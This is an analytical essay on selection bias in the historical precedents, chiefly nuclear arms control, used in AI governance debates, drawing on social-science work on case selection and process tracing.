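# Selection bias in the historical precedents used to argue for AI governance

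## How arguments from precedent work and how cases should be chosen

In debates about how to govern artificial intelligence, a precedent is a past episode cited as evidence of what will work or fail for AI. The usual examples are nuclear treaties, bans on biological and chemical weapons, biologists' pauses on their own research, and safety rules that industries wrote for themselves. These precedents are evidence rather than binding authority, as they would be in court, so they can mislead if they come from a bad sample. Selection bias is systematic error that arises when the way cases enter a sample pushes the conclusion in a predictable direction. Historical precedents are prone to it because nobody draws them at random. People remember spectacular successes and failures, and overlook both the cases with middling results and the technologies that nobody tried to control.

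Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who once headed the international body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons, made a short argument from precedent in *Time* in September 2026. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026), they cite nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as global risks that the world has governed before, and conclude that it must now do the same for AI. In its simplest form, the argument is that governments controlled X, so they can control AI.

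That conclusion follows only if three further claims are true. First, X has to be a fair example of what happens when governments try to control something dangerous, not just one of the attempts that went well. Second, whatever gets the credit for controlling X, such as a treaty, has to have caused the restraint, since some states might have held back anyway because the weapon was expensive or useless to them. Third, the same cause has to be able to work on AI. Inspection, for example, may be harder for AI than for uranium, which can be weighed, because a trained AI model is a file of numbers that can be stored on any sufficiently large disk.

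How much these gaps matter depends on how broad a conclusion the speaker draws. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign for binding international prohibitions on the most dangerous uses of AI, draws on earlier agreements about biological weapons and human cloning. Its website, as quoted by the trade outlet CoinGeek, cites the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention to show that "international cooperation on high-stakes risks is entirely achievable". If that means only that rival states can sign such treaties, one example is enough, however it was chosen. But the campaign also publishes a statement by the Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa, who says history teaches that cooperation is the only rational response to irreversible, borderless threats. Supporting that general rule requires examining cases where states faced such threats and did something else.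 Similarly, a pessimist who lists broken treaties to argue that AI is ungovernable also needs to consider the treaties that held.

### Choosing cases by their outcome

A hypothetical example shows how badly this sampling can mislead. Suppose that 40 technologies looked dangerous at some point, and that governments or scientists restrained 10 of them. Restraint here means a decision to delay, limit or give up a technology that somebody had reason to pursue. A historian studies only those 10 and finds that scientists had warned early of the danger in 8 of them. The historian concludes that early warning is the key to restraint and that scientists who worry about AI should speak up now.

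Then somebody looks at the other 30. Scientists had warned early about 24 of those as well.

| | Restrained | Not restrained | Rate of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 8 | 24 | 25% (8 of 32) |
| No early warning | 2 | 6 | 25% (2 of 8) |

On these figures, the warnings made no difference. Scientists usually warn about dangerous technologies, and the historian mistook this general pattern for something special about the restrained ones.

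Closer study of the 10 successes would not have helped, because whether warnings appear to work also depends on the other 30 cases. If scientists had warned about only 6 of those 30, the rate of restraint would be 57% with a warning (8 of 14) and 8% without one (2 of 26), and the historian would have had a good argument. If they had warned about all 30, the rate would be 21% with a warning (8 of 38) and 100% without one (2 of 2), and warnings would look harmful. In both scenarios, as in the original, eight of the 10 successes had a warning.

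Political scientists call the historian's method "selecting on the dependent variable", or more plainly "selection on the outcome", because it chooses cases by the outcome the study sets out to explain. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes (1990) told her colleagues in comparative politics that anyone who studies only cases that share an outcome collects half the information needed. Such a study shows what those cases have in common, but not whether cases without that outcome have it too. The 30 unrestrained technologies are negative cases, in which the outcome of interest could have happened but did not.

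Her main example came from economics. Several scholars had noticed that Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico all grew fast while their governments tightly controlled trade unions, and had concluded that repressing labour helps a poor country grow. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 for labour repression, using the US State Department's human rights reports, and compared the scores with growth in income per head from 1960 to 1982. In seven East Asian countries, differences in repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. Across the developing world the figure was 7%, and more repression went with very slightly slower growth. Among countries at least as advanced as South Korea, the figure was 1%.

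The East Asia specialists chose the region they knew, without intending to select for success. But East Asian countries grew by an average of 5.2% a year in that period, against 2.2% in Latin America and 1.0% in Africa, so choosing the region meant choosing countries with high growth. A writer on AI who uses only well-known treaties can make a similar mistake. If treaties become famous because they worked or because they collapsed, a writer who picks famous ones is unintentionally selecting cases by their outcome.

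The date at which a case study ends can also bias its conclusion. Geddes's example is an essay by the economist Albert Hirschman on inflation in Chile, whose figures stop in 1961. Inflation had been 33% for two years, then 5% and 10% in the next two, and Hirschman suggested that rival groups eventually learn how futile it is to keep pushing prices up. A longer run of figures shows that the drop was temporary. Others have defended Hirschman, who did say that the opposite reading was possible. Still, calling a treaty a success "so far" carries the same risk, because a few more years of evidence may change the verdict.

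### How far the rule reaches

King, Keohane and Verba stated the rule most forcefully in *Designing Social Inquiry* (1994), a textbook that applies the logic of statistics to case studies. They wrote that if every case in a study has the same outcome, researchers can learn nothing from the study about what caused it. They thought the flaw "so obvious that we would think it hardly needs to be mentioned" and advised researchers to avoid such designs. Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, quote the passage and find it too strong.

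Part of their complaint is that the rule runs together two different problems. One is a plain lack of comparison. The historian with 10 restrained technologies has no unrestrained ones, and so cannot tell whether warnings go with restraint. Collier and Mahoney agree that this costs a great deal, but they see uses for such a study all the same. It can eliminate candidates, because a factor missing from some of the successes was not essential to them. It can turn up explanations that nobody had thought of. And where little is known about an outcome, a close look at one or two instances may be worth more than a broad comparison by somebody who does not yet understand what to measure. (King, Keohane and Verba concede later in their book that the design can be a useful first step.)

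The other problem, selection bias in the statistical sense, is less intuitive. Suppose we score a large number of arms agreements on how strict their verification was (the ways in which the parties could check on one another) and how well they held. Suppose also that stricter verification does make agreements hold better. If we keep only the agreements that held very well, those with strict verification get in easily, while those with weak verification get in only if something else held them together, such as a shared enemy or a weapon that no general wanted. Within this group, agreements with weak verification held about as well as those with strict verification, so verification seems hardly to matter. In Collier and Mahoney's illustration, which uses different variables, cutting the sample this way reduces the slope linking cause to outcome from 0.77 to 0.18.

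A sample of successes can therefore hide a real cause as well as make a false one look real. Statisticians using such a sample tend to underestimate the main cause. According to Collier and Mahoney, people who write case studies run a further risk because they are good at finding causes. They find ones that really were important in those unusual cases, such as a shared enemy or an unwanted weapon, and then present them as lessons for all other cases.

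Collier and Mahoney also argued that if Geddes's East Asian sample suffered from this statistical kind of selection bias, the link between repression and growth should have looked weaker inside it than in the wider world. It looked much stronger. They suspected that the problem was her comparison set. Some of the scholars she criticised had made their claim about countries that industrialised through exports, including fairly poor ones, but her test on the more advanced countries appeared to leave out Thailand, Indonesia and the Philippines. Chile and Argentina counted against the theory because they had high repression and low growth, but they could also be read as cases where intense labour conflict had come first and wrecked the economy. If the three missing countries were added and Chile, Argentina and Uruguay were recoded, a substantial positive correlation would probably return. Collier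 and Mahoney call their own result ambiguous. Both sides agreed that negative cases were needed but disagreed about which ones to use.

Collier and Mahoney argue that the warning against choosing cases by their outcome applies to some research questions and not others. Someone who wants to know why some countries grow fast needs slow growers for contrast. Someone who wants to know why deterrence, the use of threats to keep an opponent from acting, fails suddenly in one crisis and slowly in another may need only failures. The political scientists Alexander George and Richard Smoke studied the second question, and Collier and Mahoney defend them against critics who complained that their long book contained almost nothing but failures. But Collier and Mahoney add that this defence does not cover the few points where George and Smoke use those failures to judge deterrence theory as a whole. Writers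 on AI make the same mistake when they study how three treaties came about and then draw conclusions about whether treaties work.

### When successes are enough

People often claim that a condition is necessary for an outcome, and selecting cases by their outcome does not undermine this kind of claim. A condition is necessary if the outcome never occurs without it, and sufficient if the outcome always follows from it. "No weapons ban holds without inspections" is a claim that inspections are necessary, while "Add inspections and the ban will hold" is a claim that they are sufficient.

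Dion (2011), in *Evidência e Inferência em Estudos Comparados*, the Portuguese translation of a 1998 article, explains which cases are needed to test claims of sufficiency and claims of necessity. Testing whether inspections are sufficient requires collecting bans with inspections and checking whether any collapsed. Testing whether they are necessary requires collecting bans that held and checking whether any had no inspections. Selecting on the outcome is the right procedure for this second test. Bans that failed despite inspections are irrelevant to it, because a necessary condition does not guarantee success. In the invented example, the 10 successes alone refute the claim that restraint requires an early warning, because two of them had none.

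Dion puts numbers on this with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a degree of belief when evidence comes in. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E, with the upright bar meaning "given":

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / [P(H) × P(E | H) + P(not H) × P(E | not H)]

An undecided researcher starts with a 50% belief that the condition is necessary. If it is, every success must have it. If it is not, we can suppose that half of the successes have it by luck. Finding the condition in one success then raises the belief to 67%. Four in a row raise it to 94%, and a fifth raises it past the 95% that researchers conventionally ask for. So the handful of cases that most writers on precedent have is a respectable sample.

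The figure of one half is too low for some conditions, which are present nearly everywhere. In the invented example, scientists had warned about 32 of the 40 technologies, or 80%, so finding a warning behind a success is weak evidence that warnings are necessary. By Dion's tables, a researcher needs about thirteen successes in a row if the figure is 80%, and nearly thirty if it is 90%. If the claim is softened to "almost always necessary", meaning that the condition is present in 95% of successes, the 90% case takes more than fifty successes, and few kinds of treaty have that many.

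It also matters whether the sample contains successes, failures or both. Dion discusses Richard Lebow's study of thirteen crises in which one state tested another's resolve and deterrence failed. Lebow had listed four conditions as necessary for deterrence to succeed, including a clearly defined commitment that the other side knew about. All four were present in eight of the crises, which Lebow took as evidence against deterrence theory. Dion correctly replies that necessary conditions don't guarantee success, so these eight cases are not evidence against the theory. He then counts the other five, where a condition was missing, as support for it. That seems too generous, because Lebow's sample contained only failures, so deterrence would have failed in those five cases whether or not the theory was true. Testing whether a condition is necessary for success requires examining successes. Likewise,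 even a long list of failed treaties that lacked inspections does not show that treaties need inspections to succeed.

Advocates usually want to show more than that a condition is necessary. If no ban has held without inspections, a negotiator has reason to keep inspections in the draft. But estimating how often bans with inspections hold requires also counting the ones that failed.

### Which failures count

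Adding back the cases in which the outcome did not occur raises a problem, because there are endlessly many of them. Most countries have no revolution in most years, and most inventions meet with no attempt at control. *The Possibility Principle* (Mahoney and Goertz, 2004) proposes counting as negative cases only those in which the outcome was possible. The United States had no social revolution in 1900, but nobody thinks this supports a theory of revolution, since none was in prospect.

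Besides saving labour, the rule prevents false correlations. Among the 40 technologies, warnings made no difference to the rate of restraint. If we add 60 harmless gadgets that no scientist warned about and no government restrained, the rate with a warning is still 8 in 32, or 25%. The rate without a warning falls to 2 in 68, or about 3%. Early warning now seems to multiply the chance of restraint by more than eight, but only because we added cases where restraint was never possible.

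Deciding what was possible takes judgement, which can be biased. An optimist about treaties might exclude failures on the ground that nobody could have controlled those weapons, which raises the success rate among the remaining cases. A pessimist might exclude a success on the ground that the weapon was of little use, so giving it up was no sacrifice. Either exclusion may be right in a given case, but it is suspect when made after the outcome is known. It is therefore safer to start by fixing the universe of cases, meaning the full set to which a claim applies, using stated rules before anybody looks at how the cases turned out.

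For technology the hardest cases to place are the non-attempts, the technologies or weapons that nobody seriously tried to control. Whether they belong depends on the claim. If the question is what makes a negotiation succeed, a technology that never reached a negotiating table has little to say. If the question is how often the world manages to restrain a dangerous technology, leaving out the non-attempts is a serious error, because doing nothing was one of the ways to fail. A compiler who works from a list of treaties will answer the easier question and may believe that the answer fits the harder one. (Technologies that somebody quietly dropped before building them pose the opposite difficulty, since they leave hardly any trace to count.)

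Once the full set of cases is defined, Geddes would examine all of it or draw from it at random. Collier and Mahoney doubt that random draws help when a study can cover only a few cases, and a random five from a list of forty could easily miss every success. They suggest choosing cases on purpose so that the outcomes vary about as much as they do in the full set, or choosing by the suspected cause, for example by taking agreements with strict verification and recording how each one fared. Researchers often do neither. Gisselquist reports in *Paired Comparison and Theory Development* that political scientists quite commonly admit to picking their cases largely for practical reasons and building the comparison afterwards. Advocates who write about AI are unlikely to choose their cases more strictly.

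### Tests inside a single case

Even if the sample is sound, it may be unclear whether the treaty caused the outcome in a particular case. The evidence for that has to come from within the case, from minutes, letters, budgets and the order of events. Process tracing means testing a causal claim within one case by working out what the records should show if the claim were true and what they should show if it were false.

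Mahoney's *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences* (2012) builds on a set of tests that the political scientist Stephen Van Evera named in 1997. Suppose the claim is that a treaty caused a government to cancel a weapons programme. A hoop test looks for evidence that must exist if the claim is true, such as some mention of the treaty in the programme's files before the cancellation. Failing this test seriously weakens the claim, but passing it only keeps the claim plausible. A smoking gun is evidence that would be very hard to explain if the claim were false, such as the minutes of a meeting at which ministers cancel the programme and give the treaty as their reason. Finding such minutes nearly settles the matter, but their absence means little because ministers do not write everything down. A straw in the wind is evidence that weakly favours one side, such as a retired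 official's vague memory that the treaty "was in the air". A doubly decisive test, for which archives rarely hold the evidence, would confirm the claim if passed and refute it if failed. Film of a bank robbery that shows the robber's face works this way, since it convicts one suspect and clears the others.

Bayes' rule shows why the results are so lopsided. Start again from a belief of 0.5 that the treaty caused the cancellation. Say that minutes of the damning sort would turn up 20% of the time if it did, and 2% of the time if it did not, because ministers now and then cite a treaty to dress up a decision they took to save money. A researcher finds the minutes:

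(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.10 / 0.11 ≈ 0.91

The minutes were unlikely to turn up even if the claim was true. They support the claim because they were ten times as likely to turn up if it was true as if it was false.

For the hoop test, say that the files would mention the treaty 95% of the time if the claim were true and 50% of the time if it were false, since officials discuss treaties for all sorts of reasons. The researcher goes through the files and finds no mention. The chance of that silence is 5% if the claim is true and 50% if it is false:

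(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.025 / 0.275 ≈ 0.09

The table below gives both results for each test, with invented figures of the same sort for the other two.

| Test | Chance of the evidence if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Belief if the evidence turns up | Belief if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
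| Smoking gun | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.05 |

Mahoney's own contribution concerns the two weak results, passing a hoop test and failing to find a smoking gun. Methodologists had tended to treat both as nearly worthless, but he argues that their value depends on how hard the test was. His example is Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen's claim that women in the Indian state of Kerala enjoy high status. If the claim is true, women there should be literate and long-lived. They are, and because this is rare in poor places, passing the test is substantial evidence for the claim. In the terms of the table, if the evidence would appear only 10% of the time when the claim was false, instead of 50%, passing the hoop test would raise belief in the claim to 0.90. A hoop test that every claim passes provides no support. Showing that a government knew about a treaty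 before it cancelled a weapon is close to such a test, and many popular histories of arms control offer little more evidence than that.

All of these figures are judgements. Two historians may disagree about how often ministers cite a treaty as cover, and if the true figure were 20% instead of 2%, the minutes would prove nothing. Mahoney similarly warns that each test depends on a generalisation about how people and archives behave, and that the inference fails if the generalisation is wrong. Writing the numbers out at least lets critics see which assumptions to challenge.

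Process tracing cannot correct a biased sample either, as Collier and Mahoney firmly argue. Even if a researcher proves that a treaty stopped one weapons programme, that programme may be one of the few that a treaty could have stopped.

### Where a lesson holds

A lesson can be true of every case in a well-chosen set and still fail outside it, because it may depend on scope conditions, the circumstances that must hold for it to apply. The standard example is Theda Skocpol's theory of revolution. *States and Social Revolutions* (1979) explained the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions partly by pressure from foreign rivals. Geddes tested that link on Latin American countries that, as she read the history, had the social structure the theory required as a scope condition. She found seven cases in which a country lost a war and was invaded or gave up territory, but had no revolution in the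 next twenty years. Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979 had revolutions without any such defeat. Only Bolivia, which was defeated in 1935 and had a revolution by 1952, fitted the theory.

Geddes's evidence is weaker against Skocpol's argument than it looks. Skocpol had confined the argument to wealthy, politically ambitious agrarian states that had never been colonies, and had named Mexico, Bolivia and Cuba as cases it did not cover. Collier and Mahoney point out that none of Geddes's countries met those terms, so their failure to behave like France was what Skocpol expected. Geddes could have challenged the limits by arguing that a colonial past makes no difference to how revolutions start, but she did not.

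Scope conditions are easy to abuse, since anyone can excuse a failed prediction by declaring the case outside the theory's scope. Skocpol's limits are credible because she published them before Geddes ran the test and explained that colonial rule and modern armies change how states break down. Limits on precedents for AI should also be stated in advance and justified. AI differs from nuclear weapons in many ways, most of them irrelevant to any given lesson. If a treaty held because inspectors could count missiles from the air, the relevant difference is whether anyone can count what an AI treaty would limit. If it held because both sides had come to think the weapon useless, inspection hardly matters, and the relevant difference is that governments and companies very much want AI. We have to know why the treaty held before we can tell which differences matter and whether its lesson applies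 to AI.

Three questions therefore apply to any body of precedent, from a single archive to a data set of several hundred treaties. Did the people who assembled it examine cases with the opposite outcome, and what rule did they use to find them? Do the records show that the supposed cause produced the outcome? And do the conditions that made the lesson true also hold for AI?

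## What reviews show about the precedents AI writers choose

According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Putting Private AI Governance into Action* (2025), every AI policy researcher has a favourite analogy. Its examples are cars, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, electricity, books and the internet. In proposals meant to prevent a catastrophe, the analogy is usually nuclear. Enough people have now written about AI and nuclear history to make a review of their work possible.

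### Forty-three works on nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) covers 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched two databases of academic journals, a preprint server and the open web for English-language texts that combined "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control", "nonproliferation" and "IAEA" (the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites). She added phrases such as "lessons from" and "historical precedent" to the web searches. She kept works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and explicitly used the nuclear case, then looked for more in their reference lists.

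Hatz left out works that discuss the comparison without engaging enough with a nuclear case or theory. She also left out works that make no explicit recommendation for AI, and works that propose extending existing treaties to particular uses of AI, such as autonomous weapons. These rules suit her purpose of summarising lessons, but they also exclude many of the people who think there are none. A critic who argues in a few pages that AI is too unlike uranium for the history to help has no need to study a nuclear case, so the first rule would exclude that argument. The second would exclude a historian who studied a case closely and concluded that nothing followed for AI. Hatz does discuss the critics in her text, but we can't use her 43 works to estimate how often people who examine nuclear history find it useful, because her rules came close to requiring them to.

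Hatz sorts the works by the problem they address. Some study the years around the first atomic bomb. Katja Grace wrote about the physicist Leó Szilárd, who urged his colleagues to keep their fission research secret. She judged his success limited or ambiguous at best. Other works deal with rivalry between states. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapt mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither superpower would strike first because both would perish, into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which states hold back from seizing a decisive lead in AI because rivals could sabotage the attempt. A large group examines treaties and institutions as possible models. The remaining works, which Hatz finds quite optimistic, concern safety rules within one country and draw on reactor regulation, nuclear liability law and accident reporting.

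Authors who compare AI to nuclear technology mostly cite resemblances. Both technologies came out of scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, and matter to national power. Often the argument rests on the size of the possible harm, which is a good reason to care about nuclear history but doesn't make it a fair sample of what happens when governments try to control something dangerous. The reasons Hatz lists don't include variation in outcome.

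Some authors compare nuclear efforts that had different outcomes. Boudreaux and colleagues compare the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which is still in force. Jeffrey Ding examines US attempts to share nuclear safety technology with Moscow and Beijing, including some that failed. Because such comparisons hold the technology roughly constant, they make it easier to see what else mattered, but they can't show how much depended on the technology being nuclear.

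"Nuclear history" also covers enough to give writers plenty of choice. President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech at the United Nations led to the creation of the IAEA. Cullen O'Keefe modelled his "Chips for Peace" plan on that initiative. Under the plan, participating countries would regulate advanced AI, share its benefits and restrict the supply of essential inputs to countries that stayed out. The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) starts from the same speech but recommends clear federal rules that would secure American leadership.

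### Other collections of precedents

*AI is Like…*, a LawAI report by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, catalogues 55 analogies for AI. Most are metaphors, such as a brain, an alien or "autocomplete on steroids". Only a few, including nuclear weapons, electricity and the internal combustion engine, have a history that could be checked for lessons. Maas lists the policy issues each analogy highlights. Comparing AI to nuclear weapons draws attention to races between states and to proliferation, while comparing it to electricity draws attention to industry and inequality. The choice of analogy therefore partly determines which problems people focus on, before anyone has asked whether past attempts to solve them worked.

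Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND, is unusually open about how he chose his cases. He chose nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering primarily because influential people were already proposing to govern AI along similar lines, and also because the cases differed from one another. This is a sensible way to check arguments already in circulation, but any bias in those people's choice of precedents carries over into the report.

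Vermeer's cases include failures. American export controls did not stop encryption software from spreading. In genetics, biologists observed a voluntary pause on certain DNA experiments in the 1970s, but in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies despite regulations and public warnings. One of Vermeer's main lessons is that governments control physical things much more easily than software or knowledge. But encryption is the only one of the four technologies in his table of traits without physical assets to control, so the contrast rests largely on one case. Vermeer also explains that case another way, by saying that government and industry no longer agreed on the rules. Genetic engineering does involve physical materials, yet regulations did not prevent the gene-edited babies.

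Vermeer defines a governance failure as a bad outcome that results from a breach of existing controls. Under this definition, a technology with no controls cannot count as a failure, however much damage it does, so the comparison excludes cases where no one attempted governance.

Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, complain that people who propose institutions for AI list many models from other fields but have "seldom interrogated the relevance of these models in any detail". The historians Aidinoff and Kaiser complain in *We've Been Here Before* that commentators too often rely on one episode, usually the Manhattan Project (the American wartime programme to build the atomic bomb) or the 1975 meeting at Asilomar, where biologists agreed on safety rules for their own research. Aidinoff and Kaiser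 add a case that hardly anybody else uses, the history of forensic technology in American courts.

BlueDot's reading list *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, compiled for a course on AI safety, has the best mix of precedents. It includes excerpts on the Baruch Plan, on non-proliferation, and on weapons bans that held and bans that broke down, as well as Cass Sunstein's comparison of the Montreal and Kyoto Protocols. Montreal largely eliminated chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, while Kyoto achieved only modest steps on greenhouse gases. Sunstein attributes much of the difference to American self-interest. He argues that cutting the ozone-destroying chemicals was worthwhile for the United States even if no other country complied, while meeting the Kyoto targets was not worthwhile even if every other country did. A student who read only about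 Montreal might credit the treaty's design and miss the role of American self-interest.

| Collection | How the compilers chose | Main precedents | Failures among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hatz | Keyword search for nuclear lessons | Nuclear history from 1938 onward | Baruch Plan, wartime secrecy |
| Vermeer | Models that influential people already propose | Nuclear technology, internet, encryption, genetic engineering | Encryption controls, gene-edited babies |
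| Klein and Patrick | Models for each job an AI institution might do | International agencies and scientific panels | Fragmented rules for cyberspace |
| BlueDot | Course editors' judgement | Nuclear control, weapons bans, electricity, environmental treaties | Baruch Plan, some weapons bans, Kyoto |
| Aidinoff and Kaiser | Historians' judgement | Nuclear secrecy, biotechnology, forensic technology | Nuclear secrecy |

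Nuclear technology is in every row. Genetic research and the internet recur, as do a few international bodies, above all the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and the agency that sets standards for civil aviation. Encryption, electricity and forensics are rare. None of the compilers set out to find dangerous technologies that nobody tried to control. The internet comes closest, and The Elders' *Elders urge global co-operation* does use its permissive regulation as a warning. (The Elders are a group of former leaders whom Mary Robinson chaired.)

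Vermeer studied the nuclear precedent because others were invoking it, and Hatz calls for more research partly because policymakers already use it. The precedent's popularity therefore doesn't mean that many people weighed the alternatives and independently chose it.

### An "IAEA for AI"

In spring 2023 three co-founders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, soon supported the idea. Backovsky and Bryson, writing for CIRSD, a think tank in Belgrade, list the AI experts Gary Marcus and Rumman Chowdhury among those who pushed for such a body. Horowitz and Kahn (2025) recount in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that when an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis,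 who runs Google DeepMind, whether he feared ending up like Robert Oppenheimer, he cited the IAEA as a guide.

The IAEA sets safety standards, supports research and the peaceful use of nuclear technology, and sends inspectors to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. It appeals to supporters of an AI agency because they want one body to do most of these things. But a fair test of whether international agencies can restrain a dangerous technology would also include agencies that governments proposed and never created, such as the one in the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have held a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The IAEA opened in 1957 with far weaker powers. Anyone who counts only the IAEA will overestimate how readily governments agree to international controls.

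Critics of the nuclear precedent have mostly questioned whether it applies to AI, rather than how well it worked. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, argue that the two technologies are too different. Hatz's review lists the differences critics cite: inspectors can find uranium more easily than software, AI develops faster than institutions do, private companies lead the work, and nothing has yet united governments about AI as Hiroshima did about the bomb. Horowitz and Kahn add that having any nuclear weapon, even a crude old one, transforms a country's position, while the strategic value of AI comes in degrees. Only one of the common criticisms in Hatz's review, that the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules, concerns how well nuclear governance has worked.

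RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* raises the question of why the International Atomic Energy Agency was created. Eisenhower presented the agency as a way to share civilian technology and stop the spread of weapons. He was also trying to make nuclear technology acceptable despite its risks, draw public attention away from its military side and shape the postwar order. If American ambitions were a major reason for the agency's creation in 1957, shared fear of AI may not be enough to produce a similar body now unless a powerful state wants one for its own reasons.

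Klein and Patrick observed in March 2024 that the search for a single global institution had faded less than a year after it began. They expected a patchwork of overlapping bodies instead.

### Precedents in recent proposals

The nuclear precedent was prominent again by September 2026. A diplomat campaigning to succeed Guterres called for governments to regulate AI as they do nuclear weapons (Digital Journal, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026). She also warned that a third world war would be fought with AI (Lrytas, *Kandidatė į JT vadoves*, 2026). The next day, Robinson and Üzümcü published their article in *Time*. In November, Guterres was still pressing governments to establish safeguards, this time within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026).

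People who work on arms control and nuclear safety have been less enthusiastic. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, opposed global control of AI in an interview with RIA Novosti (*Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом*, 2026). Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy told Lenta.ru that he thinks an AI version of the IAEA is unlikely because the spread of the technology is so hard to control (*Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили*, 2026).

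Plans for a pause draw on a somewhat longer list of precedents. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) want to block the training of AI systems above a set amount of computing power. They take inspiration from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, along with the inspectors for each, and from the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which member states coordinate export controls on arms and on goods with military uses. They write that together these "show how dangerous technologies can be governed". The three working arrangements are a reasonable guide to what licences, inspections and export controls look like in practice, but we can't use them to judge how likely a pause is to hold.

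### How people come to choose a precedent

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's May 2025 talk *Back to the future*, political scientist Julia Morse observed that people who fear an arms race borrow from nuclear institutions, while people who worry about uncertainty want a scientific panel like the IPCC. She argued that past institutions offer policymakers an easy template, but that each one grew out of political opportunities and limits that may not fit AI. Her observation suggests that people often start with a worry and then choose a precedent to match it, in which case the precedent illustrates their position but adds little evidence for it.

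Research on older decisions supports this. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied how American leaders decided to send troops to Vietnam in 1965. They relied most on the precedent of the Korean War, which suggested that American soldiers could stop a communist advance from the north as long as the United States did not provoke China into joining in. Khong argued that the analogy shaped the decision and was not just a way to justify it. Drawing on psychology, he proposed that leaders pick past events that come easily to mind and look similar on the surface, and then cling to them. George Ball, the under secretary of state, explained at length how Vietnam differed from Korea but failed to persuade the administration.

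Richard Neustadt and Ernest May taught officials to use precedents better, and turned their course into *Thinking in Time* (1986). One of their cases is the swine flu scare of 1976, when an outbreak at an army base in New Jersey reminded health officials of the 1918 pandemic. The government vaccinated more than 40 million Americans, but the pandemic never came. Neustadt and May advised officials to separate what they know from what they presume, and to write down how the past case resembles the present one and how it differs. This is good advice for judging how well a precedent fits, but it does less about selection, because a careful list of similarities to 1918 still leaves out the times when a new strain appeared in a few people and then died out.

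Lawyers have similar habits. In a passage that LawAI quotes, Gregory Mandel blames two mental shortcuts for the way lawyers fit new technologies into old categories: relying on whatever comes readily to mind and judging by resemblance. Both would lead people to nuclear weapons as a precedent for AI, since nearly everyone knows about them and the stakes look similar, rather than to a technology that governments quietly failed to control.

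It is less certain how much an analogy changes people's opinions. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which describing crime as a "beast" led people to favour tougher policing, while describing it as a "virus" increased support for policies modelled on public health. The "virus" group still preferred policing, but by a smaller majority.

### Uses that need no close resemblance

Hatz thinks critics of the nuclear analogy often answer the wrong question when they show that AI and nuclear weapons differ and conclude that the comparison is useless. Many of the writers she reviews are not trying to copy a nuclear institution. They use the history for concepts, for warnings, and for evidence that people once took bold proposals seriously. Hatz is right that these uses don't require the two technologies to be closely similar, and that a warning may even depend on their differences. But selection bias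 can still affect these uses, because writers choose which precedents to cite.

Selection bias matters least when writers borrow only a concept from a precedent. Al Ramiah and colleagues explain their proposed pause by comparing it to taxation: a tax code sets the rules, employers withhold tax from wages, and auditors check afterwards. The explanation would be just as clear if most tax systems let people evade tax. Mutual assured destruction likewise helps people think about AI rivalry, however the Cold War turned out. Selection bias becomes a problem when writers also draw a prediction from the precedent. For example, the argument that the threat of sabotage will keep rivals from racing to superintelligence, because the threat of retaliation kept the nuclear peace, relies on one long rivalry that happened to end well.

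Warnings are much more exposed to selection bias, because they usually come from failures alone. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. On this reading, the lesson for AI is that rivals will not accept a proposal that locks in one country's lead. Yet the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows five states to keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to every other member, and nearly every country has joined, so locking in an advantage does not doom an agreement by itself. Boudreaux and colleagues make this comparison too, and they explain the treaty by noting that the two superpowers could by then destroy each other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading. Their explanation supports a narrower warning about plans that would freeze one great power's lead over another whose consent they need. A writer who looked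 only at the Baruch Plan would have no reason to narrow the warning.

Another kind of warning is that a nuclear policy succeeded but would fail for AI. The value of such a warning depends on why the policy succeeded, as with any lesson from a successful treaty.

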